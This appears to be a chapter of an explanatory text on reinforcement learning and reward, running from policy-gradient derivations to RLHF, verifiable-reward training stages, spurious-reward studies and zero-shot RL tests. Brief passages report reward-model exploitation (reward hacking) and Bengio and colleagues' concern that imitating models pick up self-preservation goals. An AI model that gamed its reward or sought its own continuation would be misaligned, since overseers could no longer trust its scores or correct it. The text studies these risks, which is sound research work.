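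For a softmax policy, the derivative of log π(A) with respect to each logit is 1 − π(A) for the sampled action A and −π(a) for every other action a. This is target minus prediction, with the sampled action as the target. A reward step is therefore the supervised step from the chicken picture, except that the label is the action the agent sampled and the reward multiplies the correction.

The derivation also works for a whole run through a maze. The probability of a run is a long product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Murphy shows that the environment's terms then drop out of the gradient because they don't contain the policy's parameters, so the calculation doesn't require a model of the maze. The learner multiplies the return by the sum of ∇log π over all the moves. This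 is the basis of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. Murphy refines it by counting only the rewards that came after each move, since a move cannot affect earlier ones.

If the robot reaches its dock in 17 moves when 15 would have been enough, REINFORCE makes all 17 moves more likely, including the two wasted ones. The shorter route has a return of 0.86 and the longer one 0.84, but this difference favours the shorter route only over many runs.

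### An action nobody tries

For example, an agent might have two actions with logits of 0, so each has probability 0.5. It samples the first and gets a reward of 1, and the training step size is 0.1.

- The first logit changes by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.05.
- The second logit changes by 0.1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.05.

The first action's probability rises to 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.525. If the agent had sampled the second action and also received a reward of 1, the second action's probability would have risen to about 0.525 instead.

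The example can be extended with a third action that is worth 10, with all three actions starting at a probability of one third. The agent again samples the first action and gets 1. The first logit rises by 0.067 and the other two fall by 0.033 each. The third action's reward isn't used in this calculation, so the network would end up with the same parameters if that action were worth 1,000 or −1,000. The update lowers the probability of the best action from 0.333 to 0.322.

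With a probability of 0.333, the third action will soon be sampled, and one sample would raise its probability to 0.576. But if its probability were one in a million, an agent that acts 1,000 times would have a 99.9 per cent chance of never taking it, in which case its reward of 10 would have no influence on training. Actual updates use only the rewards of the actions the agent took, although the formula for the expected gradient includes the reward of every action the policy might take.

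*Small steps no more* (2025) proves a guarantee for this learner when it faces the same single decision repeatedly, each action has its own logit, and no two actions have the same average reward. For any constant step size, the probability of the best action goes to 1 in the limit, almost surely, even without a bonus for exploring.

The reason is the factor 1 − π(A), which approaches 0 as an action approaches certainty. The steps then shrink, so the probability of choosing another action cannot fall faster than roughly 1/t, where t is the number of steps. This is slow enough for the agent to keep trying other actions. If the probability were exactly 1/t at step t, the agent would expect about 14 such tries in the first million steps, and the expected number would keep growing without limit. If the probability halved at every step, the agent would expect only about one such try in total. Some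 faster policy-gradient methods reduce the chance too quickly, and with some positive probability they repeat a worse action for ever.

A guarantee in the limit can be worthless in practice, though. With a step size of 100 in the two-action example, a single reward of 1 moves the logits to +50 and −50, which leaves the other action with a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The theorem still holds, but training would have to run for an infeasibly long time before the agent switched actions.

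The guarantee also depends on each action having its own logit. In a network the actions share parameters, so even a learner with exact gradients can get stuck. Suppose a robot's steering has a single parameter w, which gives the logits −w for left, 0 for straight ahead and w for right. Going left earns 5, going straight ahead causes a collision and earns 0, and going right earns 10. If w starts at 0, the gradient is positive and the robot learns to go right. If w starts at −3, the robot goes left 95 per cent of the time and right 0.24 per cent of the time. A slight increase in w then mostly replaces left turns with collisions, so the gradient is negative and the robot learns to go left even more often. It ends up earning 5, because w would have to pass through values with a lower expected reward before the robot could earn 10.

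*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee to actions that share parameters, again for any constant step size, but only when the rewards and the actions' features meet certain conditions. The steering example must violate those conditions, since it would otherwise be a counterexample to the theorem. A large network will not necessarily meet them.

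Policy gradient therefore "optimises" reward only in the sense that it uses actions sampled from the current policy to change the parameters in a direction that, on average, slightly raises expected reward. It need not reach the best policy.

It also doesn't require the network to represent the reward. After the first step above, the network holds the logits +0.05 and −0.05. A reward of 10 with a step size of 0.01 would have produced the same logits. If someone then swapped the rewards and turned off learning, the network would still give the first action a higher probability. A network can still come to represent rewards when doing so helps. For instance, if the rewards swap often in training and the network's inputs include its recent rewards, a good policy will use them to detect each swap. Whether trained systems also pursue the reward is a separate question that depends on evidence about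 those systems.

### What a baseline changes

In practice, the learner usually subtracts a number b, the *baseline*, from the reward and uses (R − b) ∇log π(A). This leaves the expected gradient unchanged for any b that doesn't depend on the sampled action. The extra term is

E[b ∇log π(A)] = b Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇(Σ π(a)) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1, and a constant has no slope.

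Individual steps can change a lot. Suppose two actions each have probability 0.5, the worse one earns a reward of 10, and the better one earns 11. The step size is 0.1, and the table shows the change in the better action's logit.

| The agent samples | No baseline | Baseline of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| the better action | +0.55 | +0.025 |
| the worse action | −0.50 | +0.025 |
| average | +0.025 | +0.025 |

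Without a baseline, the learner takes large steps in both directions and improves only by the small difference between them. The baseline makes both samples move the learner in the right direction by the same small amount, so it needs fewer samples to estimate the gradient reliably.

With a baseline, a positive reward is no longer enough to make a sampled action more likely; the action must also do better than b. If the robot's baseline is 0.85, the 17-move run with its return of 0.84 makes its moves slightly less likely. A baseline may slow the drift away from untried actions, since a first action worth 1 with a baseline of 1 leaves all three logits unchanged. But it gives no information about those actions, so the reward of 10 still doesn't enter the calculation.

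A common choice of b is the value of the current state, which a second network often learns to predict. In such *actor-critic* methods, the policy is the actor and the network that predicts value is the critic. The critic estimates reward, so the training system as a whole contains such estimates even if the policy does not. The policy can run without the critic after training.

### Methods that store the reward

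Other methods make estimates of reward the basis of every choice. *Q-learning* estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, the return that the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each move, it shifts the estimate towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

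Here α is the step size. If all the estimates start at 0 and α is 0.1, the robot's first arrival at the dock raises the estimate for the last move from 0 to 0.1. With repetition, that estimate approaches 1, the estimate for the move before it approaches 0.99, and the one before that 0.98, so the reward's effect spreads backwards through the maze. To act, the robot picks the action with the highest Q.

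These numbers are in units of reward, so doubling every reward eventually doubles every Q. They are forecasts of return and don't record where the reward comes from, so the robot can't tell from a high Q for turning left that there is a dock at the end of the corridor.

Murphy notes three weaknesses of Q-learning. It is hard to apply when the actions form a continuous range, such as steering angles. Its estimates may diverge when a network produces them. Reducing the error in those estimates is also not the same as raising the policy's return. Like policy gradient, Q-learning gets no information about an action it never tries.

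In *model-based* methods, the agent has a model that predicts the outcome and reward of each action. The agent can use the model to *plan*, which means working out the consequences of possible actions before taking one. Methods without such a model, including REINFORCE and Q-learning, are *model-free*.

AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, plans with the rules of the game as its model. It chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations, guided by a network that proposes promising moves and estimates who will win from a given position. Training adjusts the network so that its proposed moves match the search's choices and its estimates match the final result of the game. MuZero, a successor, learns its own model, including predictions of reward, instead of starting with the rules.

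The difference shows when the goal changes. Suppose someone moves the robot's dock to another corner after training, with learning turned off.

| Method | What the system has learned or been given | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | a probability for each action | goes to the old corner |
| Q-learning | an expected return for each action | goes to the old corner |
| Planning with a model | what each action leads to, and its reward | goes to the new corner once someone updates the model |

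These distinctions are less clear in real systems. For example, if a game program's scoring rule changes, its search uses the new rule wherever it reaches the end of the game, but its network's estimates of other positions still reflect the old rule.

### Selection and control

These methods all optimise something, but at different times and in different places. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process can try out candidates, score each one and keep the best. Trying one candidate has no effect on how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. In *control*, a system gets a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies only one route, so every correction counts and affects which later corrections are possible.

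Training a robot in a simulator is mainly selection among settings of the network's parameters. Gradient descent tries one setting, then moves to a nearby one that looks better. A crash in a simulated maze does no damage, and engineers keep the final network. The finished robot in a real house is a controller. If it learned by policy gradient, it may not compare any alternatives as it drives, and could resemble a thermostat, which corrects the temperature without evaluating other actions.

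Training the robot in the house itself is much closer to control, because each crash breaks something. Demski treats the repeated choice between slot machines as control for a similar reason. One pull doesn't change the quality of the next, but the gambler wins or loses money each time, even when experimenting.

A chess program is a controller, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among simulated continuations. Its search finds moves that are good according to its model, and these may turn out to be bad in the actual game. A Q-learner selects only minimally, by picking the highest number on a list, and it doesn't simulate anything. So a maze policy and a chess program are both products of optimisation, but only the chess program is sure to be searching when it acts.

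The boundary between selection and control is not sharp. Demski considers defining selection as optimisation in which only the end result counts, but rejects the definition because evolution is clearly selection and yet every generation has to survive. The essay also raises the possibility that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system, not two kinds of system. That seems right for the chess program, which we can judge by its results against an opponent or by how well it searches its model. But the distinction is useful for the maze policy. Gradient descent selected the policy, but we can't infer from this whether it plans, so we have to examine the network or test it in new situations.

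### Many networks with the same training loss

Two networks can have different parameters and still give the same outputs for every input. For example, adding 5 to all the logits of a softmax doesn't change its probabilities. Networks can also agree on every training example but differ on other inputs, so it matters which of them training produces.

For example, suppose the robot that learns in mazes where a green lamp always hangs over the dock must choose between two corridors. Its network adds a to a corridor's logit if the dock is visible there, and b if the lamp is. In training, one corridor has both and the other has neither, so the logits are a + b and 0, and only the sum a + b affects the loss. In a new maze, one corridor has the dock and the other has the lamp, so the logits are a and b.

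| a (dock) | b (lamp) | Probability of the right corridor in training | Probability of the dock corridor in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

Gradient descent and its starting point, not the loss, determine which of these robots emerges. Because the dock and the lamp always appear together, the slopes for a and b are identical at every step, so a − b never changes. If both start at 0, they stay equal, and the robot ends up equally likely to choose the dock or the lamp in the new maze. If b starts at 1 and a at 0, perhaps because of earlier training, the robot will choose the lamp there with probability 0.73, however long it trains.

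Dive into Deep Learning includes an exercise on the same principle. In a softmax with two categories, gradient descent never changes the sum of the two weights on an input, so the initial weights determine which of many equivalent solutions it reaches. In linear models generally, gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that the training inputs span.

The strength of a signal also affects what the network learns. Suppose the camera registers the lamp with a value of 3 and the dock with a value of 1. The slope for b is then three times the slope for a. Starting from 0, the robot reaches the same training loss as before with a = 0.4 and b = 1.2. In the new maze the dock's logit is 0.4 and the lamp's is 3.6, so the robot goes to the lamp 96 per cent of the time. Training did not reward a preference for lamps, but the lamp's stronger signal made b grow faster. Once the response to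 the lamp had brought the error close to zero, little slope remained to strengthen the response to the dock.

For networks with many layers, no comparably simple rule predicts the outcome. Such a network builds its own features during training, so how strongly it responds to the lamp at the start doesn't determine how strongly it will respond at the end. The two convergence theorems of 2025 don't help, because they concern a single repeated decision and establish how well the policy does on the choices it trained on, where seeking the dock and seeking the lamp do equally well. *Small steps no more* excludes ties and leaves them as an open problem, although it suggests that the algorithm should work there too. When the choice is between two actions that each earn 1 and no baseline is used, the expected change in the logits is zero, so chance in the early samples decides which action becomes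 more likely.

A designer who can foresee the confusion can add data that distinguishes the dock from the lamp. Suppose the robot has reached a = 2 and b = 2, and the designer adds a maze in which the dock and the lamp are in different corridors and the dock is correct. The robot gives each corridor a probability of 0.5, so a step of size 0.1 raises a by 0.05 and lowers b by 0.05. An ordinary maze, where the robot is already 98 per cent right, would have raised both by about 0.002 and left the difference unchanged.

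## Are language models trained as reward maximisers?

Developers train a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, in several stages. The network processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The first stage, *pre-training*, fits these probabilities to a vast collection of existing text and uses no reward. Later stages train the same network on examples of good answers and then on rewards, so whether the model is trained as a reward maximiser depends on the stage.

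### Predicting the next token

The pre-training loss is the average, over all positions in the text, of the cross-entropy from the chicken picture, −log p(y), where y is now the next token. Suppose that at the end of letters in the training text, "Yours" comes before "sincerely" three times in four and before "faithfully" otherwise. A model that predicts exactly these proportions has an expected loss of

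−0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 = 0.562

in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693, and an overconfident one that predicts 0.95 and 0.05 has 0.787.

The true proportions always give the lowest expected loss. If q is the true distribution and p the prediction, then

−Σ q log p = −Σ q log q + Σ q log(q/p)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the prediction. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written KL(q‖p), which measures how far p is from q. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when p equals q. For the even prediction it is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131.

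An agent that received a reward of 1 for guessing the right word and 0 otherwise would do best by always guessing "sincerely", whereas a model minimises its average loss by giving "faithfully" a probability of 0.25.

Pre-training also lacks the loop between actions and observations. As with the spam filter, the dataset is fixed, so the model cannot lower its loss by steering the text towards an ending that is easy to predict.

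When someone uses the model, a program creates the loop by sampling a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and feeding the longer text back in. The model then fits the definition of a policy, with the text so far as the history and the next token as the action, but pre-training never scored it on the consequences of the tokens it produces.

### Is a pure predictor an agent?

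The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that a pre-trained model simulates agents without being one. The model continues a physicist's lecture as a physicist and a swindler's letter as a swindler. Both characters have goals, but the network switches between them whenever the text changes.

If a chess transcript shows a beginner losing, a network with a low loss should predict the beginner's blunders, whereas a network trying to win would predict good moves. "It continues the text" therefore describes the low-loss network's behaviour across many transcripts better than "it wants to win at chess".

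As with the maze policy, we can't tell from the training method whether the network plans. It may need to do some search through possible continuations to predict a grandmaster's moves accurately.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also want to build predictors that are not agents, but they raise further problems in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A model that imitates human text may also pick up human goals, including self-preservation, and could become more capable than people because many copies of it can run in parallel. If a model writes as a swindler, calling the swindler a character offers little protection when other software carries out what the character writes.

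The other problem is that predictions can influence what they predict. A published election forecast may change how people vote, so a forecaster trained on the later results could sometimes lower its loss by making a forecast that causes itself to come true. Forecasts can't change a fixed dataset in this way. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues want to keep the training objective of their proposed predictor, "Scientist AI", independent of interaction with the world. They would also ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

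Sutton agrees that a predictor has no goal, but he considers this a defect. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that predicting the next token is not a real goal because it doesn't change the world, and that imitation gives a model no standard for judging what it should have said. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which he applies this to discovery, which he says requires generating variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He argues that a purely generative model can generate variations but cannot tell which ones are good.

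Pre-training does test every prediction against the text, but the test measures only resemblance to the text, so a falsehood that people often write gets a low loss. Sutton's criticism therefore applies well to a model that has only been through pre-training and has no way to check its output. He exempts systems with some form of evaluation, such as AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming. The later stages of training also add evaluation.

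### From examples to a reward model

Fine-tuning usually begins with the same loss on different data. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a full sequence of training stages after pre-training at Amazon. The team started from a public pre-trained network with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. Their supervised stage used about 9 million examples, mainly of an assistant answering questions, solving problems and using tools.

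The loss covers only the assistant's tokens, 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion in the examples. The network still receives the user's messages and tool results as input, but this stage doesn't train it to predict them. Supervised fine-tuning therefore fits the network to one participant, unlike pre-training, which fitted it to everyone who appears in a text.

A lower loss did not always mean a better assistant. Over three passes through the examples, the loss fell from 0.84 to 0.42, then to 0.38 and 0.34. But scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving during the first pass, so Chang and colleagues continued from a version saved about halfway through.

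Writing a model answer is often harder than choosing the better of two answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r. A common formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If one option scores 1 point higher than the other, the formula gives it a 0.73 probability of being chosen. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual choice. The reward in this method is therefore the output of a network that was itself trained by minimising a loss.

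Labellers' choices are inconsistent. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known projects in which pairs of labellers agreed 68 and 72 per cent of the time. They also warn that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Reward with a penalty for moving away

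Even a perfect reward model would cause a problem if training only maximised its score. For a request such as "write a poem", the optimal policy would produce the single highest-scoring poem every time. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. Better exploration would not prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the optimum.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. Training then maximises

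J = E[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where x is a whole answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of what the best policy looks like. Writing out both terms gives

J = Σ π(x) [r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x))]

Now define π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this gives

J = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

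The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest when the divergence is 0, so the best policy is π* itself.

Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer with probability 0.9 and a polite one with probability 0.1, and the reward is 0 for the blunt answer and 1 for the polite one. With β = 0.5, the polite answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.39, which gives 0.739. Dividing 0.9 and 0.739 by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.55 for the blunt answer and 0.45 for the polite one.

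| Penalty β | Blunt answer | Polite answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

Korbak and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. With β = 0.5, training has the same effect as updating on evidence that favours the polite answer by 7.39 to 1. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so a model that could produce many equally good poems before training can still do so afterwards.

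This can still be called reward maximisation if the penalty is folded into the reward, but the reward then becomes r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)), which depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as on the answer. The objective J also violates the independence axiom. In the example, J is −0.05 for always giving the blunt answer, −0.15 for always giving the polite one, and 0.25 for giving them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. A mixture's expected utility can never exceed that of both its components, so no reward that depends only on the answer can express this goal.

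Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works more because of the penalty than because of the reward maximisation. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty degrades a model's text, and that a related method, which minimises a divergence but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They concede that their account doesn't explain some regularities in real training runs, such as why reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence.

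The formula also describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Limited training can therefore keep a model close to π₀ even when the objective contains no penalty.

### A current recipe, stage by stage

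For mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the reward model. It compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code on tests, then returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Chang and colleagues used it for several of the seven reinforcement-learning stages that followed their supervised stage. Each stage started with the network from the previous one.

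| Stage | Training tasks | Reward | Change on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | about 121,000 problems in maths, science and puzzles | 1 if a program accepts the answer | science questions, 68.2 to 73.5 |
| Coding | 29,405 problems | 1 if the code passes every selected test | programming contests, 68.6 to 75.9 |
| Following instructions | about 27,000 prompts and conversations | 1 if the answer meets every requirement | unfamiliar formatting rules, 63.8 to 77.8 |
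| General tool use | about 2,000 tasks | 1 if the database ends in the right state | customer service, 74.0 to 83.8 |
| Software work | about 4,000 tasks | 1 if the final files pass the tests | repairing software, 65.6 to 67.8 |
| Web search | about 2,200 questions | a score from a language model, with deductions | hard-to-find facts, 34.2 to 37.2 |
| Human preferences | 75,815 prompts | a reward model's score, less a penalty for length | creative writing, 38.6 to 53.0 |

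The order reflects how easily a model could exploit each reward. Programs that check answers come first, and the reward model, which Chang and colleagues consider the riskiest, comes last. A later stage can undo an earlier gain because every stage changes the same parameters. For example, the finished model scored 65.6 on repairing software, the same as before the software training stage.

In the reasoning and coding stages, the model's answer does not affect the next problem. If we treat a whole answer as one action, this is the contextual bandit from the advertising example. The three stages with tools are closer to the robot in the maze. A command can change a file or a database, and the model sees the result and may take tens or hundreds more steps before receiving a reward.

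The reasoning stage samples 16 answers to each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline for the policy-gradient step. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25, before any rescaling. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. Chang and colleagues therefore discard problems that the model always fails or solves more than 80 per cent of the time, so the model's success rate influences which problems it trains on, although no single answer determines the next problem.

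Rescaling can separate the learning signal from the size of the reward. One common method divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 with one success, that success then counts as +3.75 whether it scored 1 point more than the others or only 0.1. In the search stage, where a language model assigns noisy scores, this turns small grading errors into large updates. Pass rates on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 per cent over the run without the division, and from 49.7 to 58.7 per cent with it.

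The penalty β is zero in the reasoning stage, so the objective is expected reward minus a penalty for long answers. The Bayesian formula therefore doesn't describe this objective, although small step sizes and strict limits on each update still keep the model near its starting point. The search stage uses a small β penalty because the model's outputs became steadily more random without one.

Supervised training also contributed a great deal. On four of five benchmarks, the Amazon model outscored the finished assistant released by the base network's developer before any reinforcement learning was applied to the Amazon model. Many of the supervised examples contained answers from other strong models, such as DeepSeek-R1.

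### New abilities or more reliable ones?

The coding stage raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by 7.3 points, but raised the share solved at least once in eight attempts by only 2.3 points. This is what one would expect if training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving models many more attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it within 256 attempts about 92 per cent of the time, so a high k reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming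 and questions about images.

In one series of experiments, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives its results on those same problems, in per cent.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

The first column rises while the second falls. An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose training raises the model's probability of solving problem A from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers its probability of solving problem B from 0.02 to 0. Its average success rate in one attempt rises from 0.06 to 0.45. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the model almost always solved both before training, and afterwards it solves only A.

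Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On a set of 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had missed. Among the hardest school-level problems that the original model got right, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain its results.

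By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, produced a model that did better than the original at every number of attempts. This makes sense because a supervised loss, unlike policy gradient, can reinforce solutions that the model would never have sampled.

Yue and colleagues also tried training with a small KL penalty. The resulting model did about as well as the one trained without the penalty when given one attempt, but much worse when given 128. This is some evidence against the view that the penalty preserves the original model's diversity, although they tested only one penalty strength.

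On an easier benchmark, however, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent after 150 training steps, before falling below its starting point. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the original. They also expect that training with many rounds of interaction, as in Amazon's tool stages, could generate experience that training on single answers does not.

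### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, even a poor reward might help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on a benchmark of 500 problems.

| An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
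| it matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin with even odds lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

The random reward contains no information about mathematics. Without other mechanisms in the training algorithm, its expected effect on the parameters would be zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues traced the gain to *clipping*, a rule that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction.

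If the fraction is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72 but can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the limits cut short only the downward pushes, so on balance tokens that were already likely become more likely.

One such habit in this model was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. Before training, 60.9 per cent of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0 per cent of answers without it. The increased use of code cannot fully explain the improvement. If both success rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score to only 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points rather than the actual 21.4.

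The effect also depends heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards rarely improved Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues now write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, found that a prompt irrelevant to the task improved the untrained model by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model should be said to reason better only if it at least beats the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no further training.

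Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that results of this kind are unreliable because of *contamination*, which means test questions appearing in a model's earlier training data. The original experiments partly support this. On a competition from 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose questions were too new for any of the models to have seen, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

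*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers of the network through which random rewards activate memorised answers. But the cases it selects are questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which it treats as leaked. It can therefore show how the network retrieves such answers, but can't establish that memorisation caused the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems from datasets that Qwen's developers don't list among their sources. It found that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how spread out the model's probabilities are, and don't use any information in the reward.

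### What the 2026 studies add

Random rewards show that a higher score need not come from the information in the reward, but correct rewards may still add something. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tested this on problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model could solve some of them. The total number of problems it could solve still fell as training went on, because it became unable to solve a larger number of others. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, the share solved within 256 attempts rose above the original model's on both benchmarks.

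The losses are concentrated on problems that the original model gets right only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a method that protects these problems during training, and most of its advantage comes from not losing the ability to solve them. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. Such problems matter most when a user can make many attempts and recognise a right answer, as with code that comes with tests.

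Whether a newly solved problem counts as a new ability depends partly on how long its solution is. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length, so a model that gets better at familiar steps can start to solve problems it previously could not. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is below 1 per cent. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it completes the solution about 36 per cent of the time.

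This model has gained an ability by Yue and colleagues' measure, but it has learned no new kind of step. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly reports that, for arithmetic, training changed the probabilities of the network's final output but not its internal representation of reasoning errors.

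## How are agents tested on goals they were not trained on?

Suppose a robot learns to reach its charging dock, and an engineer then tests it by measuring how quickly it gets to the same dock. A high return shows that training worked, but not whether the robot has learned its way around the house or only the turns that lead to the dock. The engineer could find out by sending the robot to the study. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual objective limits what an agent can transfer to new goals because it depends on a single reward function.

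### Pre-train, reveal a goal, measure

Most tests of generality have three stages. First, the agent pre-trains by exploring an environment freely or learning from recordings of earlier exploration, without the reward that the tester will use. The tester then reveals a held-out goal and, finally, measures the agent's return on it. The tester repeats the last two stages with many goals and averages the returns.

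In *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, the agent must pursue the new goal immediately. The definition that Di Ventura and colleagues use allows no further training, no planning and no substantial computation once the agent has the goal, so the score reflects only behaviour the agent acquired in pre-training. They admit that "substantial" is vague. Some methods search a stored collection of policies for a suitable one, and it is unclear how much searching would disqualify a method.

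Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, writes this test as a loss. The agent turns each reward function r into a short list of numbers, z, and runs the policy π_z that it has learned for that list. If V_r(π_z) is the expected return of that policy under r, then

loss = −E[V_r(π_z)]

where the average covers the test rewards and the agent's possible starting states.

The result depends on which goals the tester draws. Suppose a robot earns an average return of 0.9 on trips to the kitchen and 0.3 on trips to the study. If the test goals are split evenly between the two rooms, the loss is −0.6. If nine in ten are in the kitchen, the loss is −0.84, although the robot is no more capable.

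An agent with unlimited memory could store the best policy for every possible reward. But a house with 100 squares, each with a reward of 0 or 1, has about 10³⁰ possible rewards. A short z therefore has to stand for many rewards, and the agent runs the same policy for all of them. Ollivier treats the choice of which rewards to group together as the central problem of zero-shot learning.

### A target state

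The simplest goal to give an agent is a state to reach, such as a particular square in the house. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the target as an additional input, so the same network can direct the agent to the kitchen or the study, depending on the target. Here z is the target. Pre-training gives the agent many targets and rewards it for reaching each one.

Early in training, most of these attempts fail and earn no reward. A technique called *hindsight experience replay* makes the failures useful by changing the target afterwards. If the robot sets out for the study and ends up in the bathroom, the bathroom is treated as the target, and the run becomes a successful example of how to get there.

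*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on fixed recordings without rewards, then tested them on reaching targets in simulated mazes and on moving objects. Its method, ZOL, succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts in one medium-sized maze. It succeeded in 30 per cent in a larger maze, where the recordings contained only separate stretches of route that the agent had to join up, and in 1 per cent on a task with two cubes. The method that ZOL builds on scored 95, 36 and 0 per cent on the same tasks, so the task affected success far more than the choice between these two methods.

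Some goals can't be expressed as a target state. For example, "clean the floor without using much energy" also depends on what the agent does along the way. For such goals, the tester has to give the agent a reward instead.
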